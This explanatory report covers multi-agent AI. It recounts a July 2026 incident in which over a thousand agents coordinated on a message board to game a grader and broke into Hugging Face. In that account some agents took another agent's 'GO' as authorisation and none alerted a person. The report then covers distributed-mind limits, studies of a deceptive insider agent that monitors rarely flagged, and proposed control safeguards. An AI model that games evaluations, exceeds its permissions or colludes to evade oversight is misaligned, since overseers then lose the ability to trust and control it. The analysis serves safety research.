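Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several intermediate goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In one case this follows from the set-up, because an agent stopped once it submitted its answer and so could not observe what happened next. The other agents could, if it arranged for a report to reach them. More time would not have helped a single agent do this, so in this case the answer to the first of the three questions is yes, even in the strict sense.

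The group's main goal was to find a general way to get past the grader, but it did not find one in the period the investigators studied. OpenAI says none of this work improved the agents' scores. The investigators ran no experiments comparing the group with single agents, and they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### One aim or many

The agents all had the same kind of goal, which was to pass their own tasks. To find out why they joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 that joined at the busiest time. Most had several reasons, including these:

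| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access that might be useful more generally | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the main reason for the attack was to learn how the grader worked (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). This suggests that many agents had separate aims that happened to coincide, since the same information would have helped all of them. The sellers that fixed prices in Anthropic's experiment were in a similar position.

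Coinciding aims do not explain why agents helped when they expected nothing in return. A post on the forum LessWrong, *when models identify as a swarm*, suggests that agents came to see themselves as members of a swarm by reading one another's messages, and then behaved accordingly. A commenter suggested instead that they were trading favours, but direct exchange was probably not the main cause, because explicit trades were very rare on the board and the investigators did not notice agents free-riding on others' work. An agent might still help in the vague hope that the group would eventually find something useful to it.

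Another possible cause is that these models learn in training to take instructions from other agents. One agent recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. This looks more like obedience than a shared identity or a bargain.

The group came closer to being a group agent in List's sense than Moltbook did. It had a goal that most members worked towards and a belief about the grader, and it acted on both. Treating it as one agent would also have helped predict its behaviour. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack soon after it began. But as Rao notes, nobody has shown that the group invented a final goal of its own.

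Some members also refused to take part in the attack, and OpenAI quotes some of them calling it "clearly unethical". But none is known to have alerted a person, and a search of the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered doing so.

### How reliable the account is

OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and nearly everything they reviewed was from 7 to 13 July. They could not study how the behaviour arose in training, or what agents did inside OpenAI's systems after that week. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions.

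The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and the investigators worry that it made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

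The basic counts are probably sound, because the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one. Judgements about motives or the quality of the teamwork are much less certain. The transcripts also come only from agents that used the board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never did.

### Swarm or tribe

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. A swarm, in Morris's sense, is a group whose members react to their neighbours, as birds do in a flock. A tribe has common knowledge that it passes on. Early humans first copied their peers, which produced norms. They then imitated people they admired, which encouraged sacrifice for the group, and finally preserved the ways of the past, which produced lasting institutions.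 Morris sees the same steps in the agents' behaviour in July, in their use of HOLD and VETO, their risky experiments, and the signatures that proved who had written a message.

The comparison is useful because the group's notes and conventions outlasted the agents that created them, and a house-hunting bee swarm has nothing similar. It is less convincing as an account of how the group developed. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of owners, vetoes and sacrifices, so the agents could use these ideas without repeating human evolution. The agents that gave up their tasks also seem to have responded more to pressure and their own calculations than to admiration for a leader. Morris adds that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, but their written reasoning cannot establish this.

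### What the incident might lead to

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, personally regards the incident as a major warning, and possibly the last before agents learn to hide such activity. The publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier typically involved single agents taking shortcuts on their own tests. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs. Compared with those cases, Cotra feels the July incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. She worries that a later group could keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, draw in each new model, and eventually control the company's work.

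"More than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to run a company. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in its public products. In later tests, using the public version's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But the July agents were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people, so the same monitoring might miss a group that did try to hide.

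Anderson, in an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, and that rogue groups will tend to be more ambitious than their members. Agents with hard goals are more likely to get stuck and seek help, so the groups that form will tend to have hard goals. This fits the large share of unsolved tasks on the board. Attempts to remove groups will tend to leave the persistent ones, which fits the board's return after OpenAI wiped it. Anderson also expects ambitious goals to spread within a group, but acknowledges that the July agents stayed focused on their test. Most of them also seem to have found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have much less influence on agents that are not trying to cheat.

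Other agents are now known to have organised in similar ways. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) report finding about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. These agents were doing web research and sharing answers, and the researchers believe they were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Anderson also describes agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that coordinated across separate tests, so OpenAI's training cannot be the whole explanation, although Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents to work together in a similar way.

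## How distance limits a single mind

In the most ambitious version of the idea, one superintelligence would span a planet or extend across space. The agents on OpenAI's message board could read a new post as soon as they checked for it. The parts of a planet-sized system would wait longer for messages from one another, because no signal travels faster than light. How much this delay matters depends mainly on how fast the system thinks.

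### What a delay is like for a fast mind

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message to the far side of the Earth takes about 0.1 seconds. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom imagines a digital mind that runs a million times as fast as a human brain and could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. People hardly notice a delay of 0.1 seconds, but for that mind it would be like 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

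| Distance | One-way delay | What it is like at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres of fibre in a data centre | 0.5 microseconds | half a second |
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |
| Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 6 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 42 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that light is about a million times as fast as a jet plane. To a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, a call to another continent would therefore seem to take about as long as the flight does to a person. Such minds might prefer to run in the same building if they needed to talk often.

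Today's agents are much too slow for message delays on Earth to matter. In the Navier–Stokes run, the average agent wrote about 41 tokens per second, so it would have written about four while a message crossed the world. It sent a message roughly every 20 minutes, nearly as long as light takes to reach Mars at its farthest. A swarm whose agents send messages this rarely could work across Earth and Mars without losing much, although an agent that asked a question would have to wait for the question and the answer to travel between planets.

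### Sandberg's very large computers

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, examined what physics allows for computers as large as planets, sometimes called Jupiter brains. He measures the effect of delay with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

S is roughly the number of steps one part completes while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second per step, so S is about 1 and no part of the brain gets far ahead of the others.

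The human mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in 0.1 seconds, before delays began to limit it. The Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres across, so a planet-wide mind is possible if it thinks no faster than a person. By the same calculation, a mind a million times faster could extend only 30 metres.

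One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its processors are 0.3 millimetres across and take a trillionth of a second per step, which gives the whole system an S of about 40 billion. The processors form a thin layer at the surface, and even if only 1% of the links between them are long, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors.

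Running a mind more slowly can leave it less unified if it also grows to the largest size that cooling allows. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a sphere of densely packed circuits that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. At full speed, its radius can be at most 470 metres. At 3% of that speed, it produces a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so its radius can be 470 kilometres. Signals can travel about 30 times as far in one step, but the sphere is 1,000 times as wide, so it contains about 30,000 times as many regions that are each small enough to stay synchronised.

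Sandberg concludes that a very large mind would need tightly linked local parts, with slower levels above them that coordinate over longer distances. The brain works somewhat like this. Fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems regulate them when necessary. The conscious mind still feels unified and often takes credit for things the lower levels did hundreds of milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more levels could be much larger without losing this unity.

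The comparison with the brain is only partly convincing, because the brain's low-level systems are simple. The reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove cannot make its own plans. In a planet-wide mind running a million times as fast as a person, a local part that sent a question to the far side of the Earth would wait 56 hours of its own time for the answer. It could make and abandon several plans while it waited. The top level would then be more like a head office with very independent branches than a conscious mind with reflexes.

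Experiments with much smaller teams give some support to the idea of loosely linked parts. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided up the work themselves, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work, or started tasks before the parts they needed were ready.

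Assigning tasks in advance had a drawback too, because agents waited longer for slow teammates. The agents were not far apart, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of distance. But most of these conflicts arose when agents did not know what the others were doing, which would happen more often with longer delays. Distant parts of a mind should therefore do best when they rarely need to work on the same thing.

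### Consistent or available

Computer scientists have a precise account of this problem, because companies often keep copies of one database in several cities. The CAP theorem concerns three properties such a system might have:

- **Consistency** means that the system answers as if there were only one copy of the data, always up to date.
- **Availability** means that every request eventually gets an answer.
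- **Partition tolerance** means that the system keeps working when the network splits into groups that cannot communicate.

When the network splits, the system has to give up either consistency or availability. Suppose a single mind has one part on Earth and one on Mars, and both can spend from a shared budget of 100 units. The link fails, Earth spends 80, and then Mars wants to spend 50. If Mars goes ahead, they spend 130 units in total. If it waits until it hears from Earth, it may miss its chance. Being more intelligent does not help. Gilbert and Lynch explain in their proof sketch in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that a part that receives no messages cannot tell whether the other side has acted.

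Eric Brewer, who proposed the theorem, argues in an article on InfoQ that people often overstate it, because splits are rare and a system can be both consistent and available the rest of the time. That is more reassuring for a company with a few data centres than for a fast mind. He also points out that in practice a split is a time limit on communication. If no reply has come by the time a decision is due, the system must either proceed or give up, whether the link is broken or merely slow.

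Distance alone can split a fast mind. If a mind a million times as fast as a person needs an answer within what feels like a minute, it has 60 microseconds. In that time it can get a reply from parts up to 6 kilometres of fibre away, so it must decide without consulting any part farther away.

A system can make different choices for different operations. In Brewer's examples, a database might accept duplicate entries during a split and clean them up later, but delay charging a credit card until the link returns. A distributed mind could similarly let each part gather information freely but require agreement before any irreversible action.

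The parts would still have to merge their records afterwards. This is easy if each side has only added things, and harder if one side has removed some. Brewer describes how Amazon merged two versions of a shopping cart by keeping every item that was in either, so items the customer had deleted could reappear. Similarly, if Mars discovers that a belief is false while Earth still holds it, combining their beliefs would bring the error back. To prevent this, Mars would have to record that it had rejected the belief, and preferably why.

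### Members that lie

The discussion so far has assumed that the parts send honest messages but can lose contact with one another. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) analysed what happens when some members of a group send false or contradictory messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, published by the same three in 1982, presented the problem as one of generals who must agree on a battle plan although some are traitors. With ordinary unsigned messages, a group of *n* members, *f* of them faulty, can guarantee agreement only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

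Three members cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them lies. Suppose A tells B to go, but C tells B that A's order was to wait. Either A gave two different orders or C is lying about what A said, and B cannot tell which.

A fourth member solves the problem. A sends an order to B, C and D, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of its three reports. Suppose A is the liar and tells B and C to go but D to wait:

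| Member | Order from A | Reports from the other two | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | go | go (C), wait (D) | go |
| C | go | go (B), wait (D) | go |
| D | wait | go (B), go (C) | go |

The honest members all do the same thing. If D is the liar instead, A tells everyone to go, and B and C each hear "go" from A and from each other. "Go" is still the majority despite D's false report, so B and C follow A's order.

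By the same rule, seven members can tolerate two liars and 1,000 can tolerate 333. Pease and colleagues showed that digital signatures reduce the requirement to 2*f* + 1, because nobody can misreport what another member signed. With three members, B and C could compare A's signed orders and catch the contradiction. Some of the agents in the July incident had begun to sign their messages, but a signature that proves who wrote a message doesn't prove that the message is true.

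Agreement also takes time. Anand and Pappas (2026) note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that exact agreement requires at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages to guard against *f* liars. If members are on opposite sides of the Earth, guarding against one liar takes at least two rounds, or 0.2 seconds, and guarding against 333 takes at least 334, or about 33 seconds. For a mind a million times as fast as a person, that would be like spending a year on a single decision.

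### Agreement among language models

These theorems prove that a suitable procedure exists, but not that a group of language models will follow one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. Even with no hostile members, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. Most failures happened because the group ran out of time, not because it agreed on a bad value. Merely telling agents that there might be a traitor reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

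Anand and Pappas found that a simple filter helps agents agree. Before an agent sees the others' proposals, the filter removes the highest and lowest, taking as many from each end as there might be hostile members. With one possible hostile member, the proposals 3, 20, 21, 22 and 49 become 20, 21 and 22. In groups of 17 with two hostile members, well within the theoretical limit of five, agents agreed in all ten runs with the filter and in zero to eight of ten without it, depending on how random the model's output was. However, the hostile agents pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and a cleverer one could propose numbers in the middle. It is also unclear how to apply the filter to plans, which have no obvious highest or lowest.

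A group can also keep order by having a leader, but a faulty leader can delay the group until the others replace it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) therefore proposes a leaderless design, in which agents score the proposed answers and combine the scores so that a dishonest minority has little effect. This should help more over long distances, where each failed leader would mean another series of slow messages.

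Persuasion is a more serious problem than false reports. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained one member of a group of four to mislead the other three. The honest agents' rate of agreement on a number fell from 46% to 14%, and their accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions fell from 69% to 25%. A group of four with one liar satisfies the 3*f* + 1 rule, and the insider's answer did not count in the final vote. The rule protects honest members from being outvoted or confused about who said what, but not from being convinced by a bad argument. An AI monitor flagged the insider in only 13% of debates. Retraining the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed its effect.

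Agents can also mislead one another unintentionally. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents switched to another agent's answer in 29.3% of cases after seeing only which answer it had chosen, even though they had kept their own answer when simply asked to reconsider. Some of these switches corrected mistakes. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that promising agents payment only for correct answers did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers. A false belief could therefore spread through a distributed mind even if every part were honest.

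Several of these studies used small or older models, and Berdoz and colleagues found that the larger of their two models did much better (67.4% against 15.8%). Mythos 5 also did far better than older models in Anthropic's tests of unreliable scouts. Better models may well solve most of the practical problems, but the theoretical limits apply however intelligent the members are.

### How separated parts drift apart

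Copies of one mind stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences. Suppose the copies on Earth and Mars both start out giving a plan a 50% chance of working. Earth then finds three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the plan will work as if it will fail, and Mars finds three equally strong pieces against it. Earth's odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 in favour, or 89%, while Mars puts the chance at 11%. Neither copy has made a mistake, and if they share all six pieces of evidence, both return to 50%.

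The two parts can therefore resolve differences in belief, at least if both have kept their evidence and still weigh it the same way. Differences in aims are harder to resolve. If the part on Mars comes to care more about its own survival than about the common plan, facts sent from Earth may not change that. A neural network that continues to train stores new knowledge in the same weights as its values, so learning can change both.

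Shulman argues that if human brains were copied in software, competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. This is plausible where groups compete and can quickly replace disloyal members. It is less plausible for a group spread across several stars, because one part could pursue its own aims for years before the others found out.

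One remedy is to fix the goals of every part in advance and keep learning from changing them. The parts could still disagree about how to achieve those goals, as Earth and Mars do about the plan. Any mistake in the original goals would also be permanent, or at least very hard to correct in every part.

Regular synchronisation would allow corrections, but it takes time. If the parts stop work for a period *d* to exchange updates after each working period *w*, they lose a share *d*/(*d* + *w*) of their time. A mind a million times as fast as a person, with parts on opposite sides of the Earth, needs 0.2 seconds for an exchange of messages. If it does this after every week of its own time, which is about 0.6 seconds of real time, it loses a quarter of its working time. If one part were on Mars at its farthest from Earth, keeping the loss to a quarter would require the parts to work separately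 for about 250 years of their own time between exchanges, during which they could drift far apart.

These figures are for short messages. Copying a full set of weights would take much longer, and overwriting one part's weights with another's would erase whatever the first part had learned on its own.

The parts could also make commitments before they separate. Earth and Mars could agree that each may spend 50 of the 100 units without asking. Together they could not overspend the budget, and both could act immediately. But Mars would have to stop at 50 even if it urgently needed 80 and Earth needed nothing. Commitments also work only for situations the parts foresaw, and each part would have to trust the other to keep them, since news of a violation would arrive late.

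### Omnipresent, but not all at once

Such a system could be omnipresent in the ordinary sense that a large company is present in many countries. It could see and act wherever it had a part, and unlike a company, it could have a full copy of its general abilities in each place. But no part could know what was happening everywhere at that moment. A part on Earth would get news from Mars that was between 3 and 22 minutes old, and news from the nearest star beyond the Sun that was over four years old.

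Whether it would also be one mind depends partly on what a mind is. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark, 2014) considers integration as one of four principles that may distinguish conscious matter from other physical systems. If a mind has to be highly integrated, a fast system spread over the Earth looks more like many minds than one, because each part would do days of thinking between sending a message and getting a reply. A planet-wide system that thought at human speed would be much more plausible as a single mind.

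A group agent in List's sense needs less integration because it can act slowly. The same system could therefore plan the next century as one agent while acting from second to second as many. Sandberg's later post makes a similar point about a very fast civilisation, which as a whole might find the universe moving at a convenient speed while its individual members found it frozen. Across interstellar distances, a single agent could carry out only very slow projects. The parts might share an origin and keep their original commitments, but each would think and act mostly on its own.

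## Proposals for governing a superintelligence made of many agents

If the parts of a superintelligence act mostly on their own, controlling any one of them will not control the whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, therefore proposes rules for how agents deal with each other as well as rules for the agents themselves. The paper is mainly about AGI, which it defines as a system that can do any task people routinely do, but the researchers intend the same safeguards for a network that later becomes superintelligent.

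### General intelligence in pieces

Most safety research assumes a company will build AGI as a single system, which it can test and correct before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may instead arrive as a patchwork, a network of narrower agents that are generally intelligent only as a group. In their example, someone wants a financial report that no available agent can produce alone. Agent A divides up the work. B finds news and company filings, C extracts the figures, D writes code to analyse them, and A combines the results. A network that could do this for nearly every kind of task would be an AGI even if none of its members were.

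They expect this mainly because of cost. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day. A small model can do 950 of them for 1 cent each, and the other 50 need a leading model at $1 each. Using the leading model for everything costs $1,000, while giving each task to the cheapest model that can do it costs $59.50. Firms therefore have a reason to buy many specialised agents and a program that assigns tasks to them.

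But the saving depends on the price gap. If the leading model's price fell to 2 cents, the firm would pay $20 a day to use only that model and $10.50 to mix models, and the difference might not justify the trouble. Tomašev and colleagues also point to the weaknesses of single models, most of which could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. This reason has weakened, because models now often complete tasks that take a day or more. And the swarms that worked on Navier–Stokes and Fermat's Last Theorem consisted of copies of one strong model, not narrow specialists.

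A patchwork could still form without anyone intending it. The network will stay sparse while connecting agents is expensive, but if common standards make connections almost free, it could become dense faster than people can build safeguards. A better coordinating program could also suddenly make the network more capable, because the agents would already have the skills it needed. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the change at first.

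The idea owes much to Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a mind that pursues goals, and suggested it could instead be a large collection of services, each doing a particular job. AI could also come to do the jobs involved in developing new services. If a customer wanted a translation from a language that no existing service handled, the system would develop a translator. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler says that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. In an earlier EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described agents as useful products of such a system rather than its centre.

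Much of the appeal of Drexler's model is that each service does one limited job. A patchwork AGI is less reassuring because its members are agents that may choose their own partners, buy skills from one another and delegate work. It could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hired human experts only for narrow tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

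### A market with four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and from real financial systems. They propose four layers of safeguards because they assume each will sometimes fail. Suppose a pension fund wants the financial report described above before it buys shares in a company, and its agent A goes to the market to hire B, C and D.

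One layer covers the agents themselves. Before an agent can take any work, it needs a certificate that it resists manipulation by other agents. It must run in its own enclosed environment and leave a record that people can audit. Authorised people must be able to stop it safely. Stopping one agent is not enough if others carry on with the work it gave them, so the market must track every task that one agent passes to another.

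Another layer is the design of the market in which agents hire one another. Each agent has an identity that it cannot forge, tied to a legal owner, and a registered role that limits what it can do. For example, an agent may be allowed to read company filings but not to buy shares. When one agent hires another, their contract sets the payment and the conditions, and a separate AI judge decides whether the hired agent has met those conditions.

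For important jobs, B would also have to put up a bond, which it would lose if an overseer found that it was malicious or negligent. Suppose the bond is $1,000 and B could gain $200 by faking its data. Even if B keeps the $200 when caught, it would lose money on average by faking if the overseer catches more than one case in five. A larger bond would deter faking even with a less reliable overseer, but it would also keep out small firms.

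The market would charge agents for harm they do to others, as a pollution tax does. If agent C fills a shared database with summaries that are 95% repetition, every other agent has to search through them. If this costs 2,000 agents one cent each, C should pay $20. Careful agents also need protection from cheaper rivals, since safety checks take time and computation. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay more for certified agents, but concede that the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance.

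The third layer is monitoring. Suppose message traffic between A's team and some other agents suddenly rises a hundredfold. A circuit breaker, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading, could first raise the price of each message, then limit how many the agents can send, and finally pause all non-essential activity while people investigate. Other monitors would look for groups that are gaining computing power and skills unusually fast. Independent inspectors would have the authority to step in, and specialists would regularly test the market by attacking it.

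Regulation is the last layer. If a false figure in the report costs the pension fund money, investigators can use the market's records to trace it to the agent that introduced it, and the law has to determine who pays. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover the riskiest. Governments would limit how much power any group of agents could accumulate, and would need common standards so that dangerous agents could not evade regulation by moving abroad.

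Several layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. They would protect the fund much less if the AI judges, monitors and traders all ran on the same model.

The separation between the market and the world is also hard to maintain, because the market is only useful if it affects the world. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve important actions before they take effect. If 100,000 agents each request approval for one action an hour, and each review takes two minutes, over 3,300 reviewers must be working at all times. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human approval may become impossible at this scale. They suggest that weaker AI systems might help oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research.

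### How to tell that a group has become one agent

Overseers also need to know whether they are dealing with many agents or with one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. But these are mainly signs of ability, and a group can be very capable without having aims of its own.

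Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as one agent's rational pursuit of a goal. List makes a similar claim about companies and states, but Jørgensen and colleagues define the idea mathematically.

They compare two causal models of the same group. The detailed one contains every member, and the simple one replaces some or all of them with a single agent that has a single goal. The simple model is a valid summary if, for every change in some chosen set,

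summary of what the detailed model does after the change = what the simple model does after the corresponding change

The changes are essential because almost any record of past behaviour is consistent with some goal, so a useful model must also predict what the group would do in different circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude empty cases, such as describing a rock as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. That description never yields a false prediction or an interesting one.

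The first example is a common design for learning programs that has two parts. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose turning left brings a reward of 3 and turning right brings a reward of 5. The critic learns this, and the actor turns right. If someone raises the reward for turning left to 8, the critic revises its prediction and the actor turns left. A single agent with the goal of getting reward would do the same in both cases, so the pair is a collective agent with that goal, even though neither part has it.

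Members can also share a goal without forming a collective agent. Suppose two agents each choose plan X or plan Y. Both get 2 points if they both choose X, 1 point if they both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. One agent that controlled both choices would always pick X twice. Two separate agents may get stuck on Y because neither gains by switching alone, and then treating them as one agent gives the wrong prediction. If each instead chooses the plan that would be best if both chose it, they always pick X and count as one agent. Whether copies of a model form a collective agent may therefore depend on how they reason about one another, even when their goals are identical.

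Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. For comparison, they also made predictions that ignored the change:

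| How each country decides | Error if countries are agents | Error if the change is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises citizens' total benefit, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The same citizens look much more like one agent under some procedures than under others, which is consistent with the discursive dilemma. The result in the first row was predictable, because in that case a country is mathematically guaranteed to behave like a single agent, so the success with the median vote is more informative. The failure in the last row is partly due to chance, since a fixed prediction cannot take into account which citizen will decide.

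Jørgensen and colleagues only suggest how one might apply the test to language models. It requires changing the agents' circumstances many times and checking the predictions, which is feasible in a sandbox but hard in a live economy. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a meaningful agent if its members would never change their strategies in response to anything. This result is little help with language models because they respond to nearly everything they read.

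### Safe agents in an unsafe group

The control objection is partly about testing, because a group can be dangerous even if every member has passed its safety tests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with dozens of contributors, distinguish three ways a group can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), or agents may cooperate when they ought to compete (collusion). Anthropic's experiments with copies of Claude produced all three. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely:

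| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, or deceive one another |
| Network effects | A small error or a new connection changes the whole group's behaviour |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a runaway loop |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot withdraw their threats |
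| Emergent agency | The group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers find new weaknesses, or combine agents into new weapons |

There is good evidence that abilities can combine in this way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that did not. Each model alone succeeded at producing insecure code less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time. A company that tested either model by itself would have underestimated the danger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that tests of single agents cannot predict what groups will do.

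There is less evidence for dangerous group goals. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of advanced agents forming a collective agent, or of a collective agent posing an obvious risk. The July 2026 incident is now a candidate, although most of the agents involved seem to have joined for their own reasons.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, is mainly about selection pressure. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Next time, fewer captains will turn back. Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarm" for a population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even if each agent is aligned individually. They expect this because aligned agents do not necessarily form an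 aligned collective, and because some agents in any real environment will not be aligned at all.

They compare the agents' situation to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a common authority and cannot trust one another. The comparison is somewhat overstated. Agents may have no authority of their own, but the companies that run them answer to courts, regulators and customers. The problem arises when nobody can tell who owns an agent, which the register of owners that Tomašev and colleagues propose is meant to prevent. The register would not help with agents whose owners never register them.

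### Stopping the group and finding who is responsible

The danger of lacking an off-switch depends on who owns the agents. In July, OpenAI was able to shut down every agent in the test because they all depended on its computers, but it did so late. A network of agents owned by thousands of companies in many countries would be much harder to stop, because no single person would have the authority and a complete halt would interrupt every useful service that relied on the network. Hammond and colleagues add that people may be unable to recall agents released as open source.

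People may also fail to use a switch when they have one. Hammond and colleagues mention an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. Agents can exchange messages in far less than a minute, so people would probably have to leave the first response to automatic circuit breakers.

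It may also be unclear who should pay for the damage. The law often holds people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an agent could have expected the harm, neither may be liable. With several agents, a court also has to divide the blame. Hammond and colleagues point to an existing rule, joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. If agents from three liable companies together caused a loss of $90,000, the victim could claim it all from one company, which could then seek contributions from the other two. But the rule only helps once a court has found the companies liable.

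Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic, because company law already treats a group as a single legal person. That precedent is useful for agents that one firm has deliberately organised, but less so for a patchwork that formed by itself, which, unlike a company, might have no directors, property or address.

A much simpler proposal than four layers of safeguards is to ban large swarms. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that agents need people to supervise them and that nobody can keep track of more than perhaps ten. But a ban would have ruled out both Fermat teams, whose proofs people could trust without following each agent because Lean had checked them. It also might not have prevented the July incident, in which OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. To cover such cases, the law would have to limit how agents can communicate as well as how many a company puts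 on one task.

### Why many agents might be safer than one

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Regulators could set rules for transactions they can see, without having to understand what goes on inside an opaque mind.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) also argue, in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, that scientific breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of AI agents, because where one agent gets stuck, another may not. For decades, most doctors thought that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. A team in which some agents take risks and others check the evidence could be both inventive and reliable, which is hard for a single agent.

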